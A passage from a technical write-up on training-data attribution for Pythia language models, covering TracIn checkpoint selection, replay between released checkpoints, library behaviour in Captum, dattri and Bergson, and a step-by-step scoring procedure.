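For a fixed total number of checkpoints, this is smallest when $n_s$ is proportional to $W_s\sigma_s$. If the gradient product varied equally throughout Pythia's run, the first fifth should get about seven times as many checkpoints as the last. If it varied twice as much in the first fifth as in the last, the first fifth should get about fifteen times as many.

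A small pilot can replace guesses about $\sigma_s$. Scoring 100 sequences at all 154 checkpoints takes 15,400 gradients, about 0.01% of a training run. One can then look for a small subset of checkpoints that gives nearly the same scores and check it on another 100 sequences. This compares the subset with the full set of released checkpoints, but not with a dense sum.

### Three checkpoints, or the last ten

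Recent work often uses very few checkpoints. FG-Trac, the record-keeping system described in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, uses three in all its experiments. Its selection rule closely follows Garima and colleagues' advice, avoiding the noisy start and the flat end of training. To save more computation, it uses only the last layer's gradients.

As a check, the researchers looked up the scores of one deer photograph from CIFAR-10. Its strongest positive scores, from 8.85 to 12.14, were with other deer, while frogs, cats and horses scored around −1.6. This looks sensible, but it is weak evidence that three checkpoints are enough. For a classifier's last layer, the gradient product is

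$$\big[(q-y)\cdot(q'-y')\big]\,(x\cdot x'),$$

where $q$ and $q'$ are the predicted probabilities for the two images, $y$ and $y'$ are their labels written as lists of zeros with a single one, and $x$ and $x'$ are the inputs to the layer. An untrained network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 already has a first factor of 0.9 for two images with the same label and −0.1 for two with different labels. If the layer's inputs are never negative, as is common, images of the same class support each other at any checkpoint, including one from before training. The researchers didn't compare three checkpoints with a larger number.

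In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed TracIn by summing over the last ten epochs of training. They varied the total length of training, so they tested the timing of the checkpoints, not their number or spacing. They judged each setting by the linear datamodeling score, using 50 retrained models.

Some other attribution methods take their gradients from a chosen epoch. For most of those tested, the choice of epoch was among the settings that most affected the accuracy of the scores, and a later epoch sometimes made them worse. Epoch 5 was the best choice for a handwritten-digit classifier but a poor one for a network that distinguishes two classes of CIFAR-10 images. Using the last few checkpoints is therefore a questionable default for TracIn too, especially if the model has converged by then.

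They also point out that tuning such settings takes a lot of compute because each evaluation needs retrained models. Training 50 Pythia models on half of the data each would take as much compute as 25 full runs. If the target is the dense sum rather than the effect of retraining, testing by replay takes much less compute.

### Filling the gaps by replay or retraining

Choosing among the released checkpoints doesn't help with changes that happen between two of them. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training data behind induction heads and judged the usual public checkpoints too coarse to capture the heads' rapid formation. They therefore trained the Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights from scratch, using the official settings but saving far more often while the heads formed. In the smallest model, the heads formed between steps 1,000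 and 2,000, and Pythia's regular schedule has no checkpoint between those steps.

They used a form of influence function restricted to the weights of a single attention head, not TracIn. They scored every sequence in the chosen period, about a million per model, instead of a sample. Then they repeated the training with at most 10% of the sequences changed. Removing the top-scoring sequences delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating those sequences sped it up. Removing or duplicating random sequences had little effect.

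These results support the scores, but Chen and colleagues didn't compute the same scores from Pythia's regular checkpoints, so we don't know whether saving checkpoints more often helped. Exact timing may matter less than the speed of the change implies. When they replaced the high-scoring sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-scoring ones from 400 steps earlier or 500 steps later, the replacements still worked better than random sequences.

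All the training and evaluation took about 800 hours on A100 GPUs. Scoring took 11.6 of those hours for the smallest model and 47.3 for the 160-million-parameter model. Retraining is practical when the change of interest comes early, since the first 2,000 steps are only 1.4% of a Pythia run.

However, a model trained from scratch may end up with different weights from the released one, even with the same data order, settings and random seeds. This hardly matters for studying how induction heads form in general. To find out what a document did to the released model, it is better to replay from a released checkpoint, which requires three things:

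- **The data order.** EleutherAI's script rebuilds each Pythia batch.
- **The optimizer state.** Some Pythia releases include it. For the others, the gradients of the previous 90 batches can approximate the first moment as well as the second.
- **Comparable arithmetic.** A different number format, processor or division of the batch among processors can change the rounding. Training of this kind also usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, which a 16-bit release rounds off.

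Small rounding differences can grow. In one of Lee and colleagues' models, they grew by about 0.45% per step, a rate that would make a difference about 90 times as large over 1,000 steps. Restarting from each released checkpoint keeps the differences from building up over the whole run.

The next released checkpoint provides a test of the replay. If the interval runs from checkpoint $c$ to checkpoint $c'$, and the replay ends at weights $\tilde w_{c'}$, the relative error is

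$$r=\frac{\|\tilde w_{c'}-w_{c'}\|}{\|w_{c'}-w_c\|}.$$

An exact replay gives 0. A value near 1 means that the replay ended about as far from its target as the model moved during the interval, so the replay's intermediate weights are not a reliable record of the original run.

Replay can also replace coarse scores altogether. It processes all of the roughly one million sequences in the interval, which is as much work as computing their own-interval scores. If the software records each sequence's gradient during training, the only other requirement is a test gradient at every step. This adds 1,000 gradients per test example, or about 1% more work for ten test examples.

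An own-interval score therefore saves computation only when it covers a sample or a shortlist. When every sequence in an interval needs a score, replay gives dense scores for nearly the same computation, if the starting state is good enough. Coarse scores still have the advantage when new test examples arrive later, because they can reuse stored training gradients.

### What the software does

If the user gives Captum's TracInCP class a folder, it treats every file in the folder as a checkpoint and scores every training example at each one. For Pythia's full dataset, this takes as much compute as 154 training runs. Captum weights each checkpoint by the learning rate that its checkpoint-loading function returns. Users can supply their own function, so the simplest way to get correct interval weights is to have it return the summed learning rate of the interval instead.

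One can compute own-interval scores by running Captum separately on each interval, with that interval's sequences and a single checkpoint. By default, Captum uses all layers and computes gradients one example at a time, according to its reference page, *Influential Examples*. The faster batch option supports only linear and two-dimensional convolutional layers, so language-model users would have to select layers by name to use it. Captum's gradient product also does not correct for Adam.

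The dattri-LLM library works from saved checkpoints or during training. It labels each score with the example and the step, so users can keep only the scores from steps that trained on that example. It can also record gradients while an ordinary training script runs, which makes it suitable for replay. To apply Adam's rescaling, it needs the optimizer state from the step that used the example.

Liu and colleagues describe Bergson, another open-source attribution library, as storing full or projected gradients for later use and recording them during training with the Hugging Face Trainer. Users can compute either kind of score from the stored gradients, so the choice of visits and weights still matters.

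A toy case is the safest way to check the weighting in any of these libraries. Example A from the two-checkpoint model at the beginning should score 0.45 with learning-rate weights and 4 with equal weights.

### A procedure for Pythia

1. Choose the score: own-interval for what a document did in the actual run, or all-checkpoint for what similar text tends to do. For the effect of deleting a document, use a method that follows its effect through later steps. Such methods can work well over short runs. In a GPT-2 run of only 16 steps, Liu and colleagues' implementation of AdamW-influence reached a Spearman correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects of removing single sequences.

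2. Assign each candidate sequence to its interval, or to both intervals if the deduplicated data repeats it.

3. Apply Adam's rescaling and set the weights, using the learning rate at the visit for an own-interval score and the summed learning rates for an all-checkpoint score.

4. Replay a few intervals, chosen for their share of the learning rate as well as for likely trouble. Starting points near steps 1,000, 25,000, 42,000 and 64,000 would cover the fast early changes and part of the long middle stretch that Nishida and colleagues did not test. The four replays cost 2.8% of a training run. In each interval, save the weights at 50 random steps and take 20 sequences from each of those batches. Scoring these 1,000 sequences with both the exact and the checkpoint weights takes only about 2,000 training gradients.

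5. Report the agreement separately for each interval, including the correlation, the ratio of the average coarse and dense scores, the overlap among the top documents and the replay error $r$. State the type of score, the interval weights and the treatment of Adam alongside these figures.

6. Recompute the most important scores exactly. Replaying from the last checkpoint to a document's visit takes 500 steps on average, or 0.35% of a training run, so checking ten documents from different intervals costs about 3.5%. If exact scores change the order of these ten substantially, treat the rest of the coarse ranking as a shortlist.
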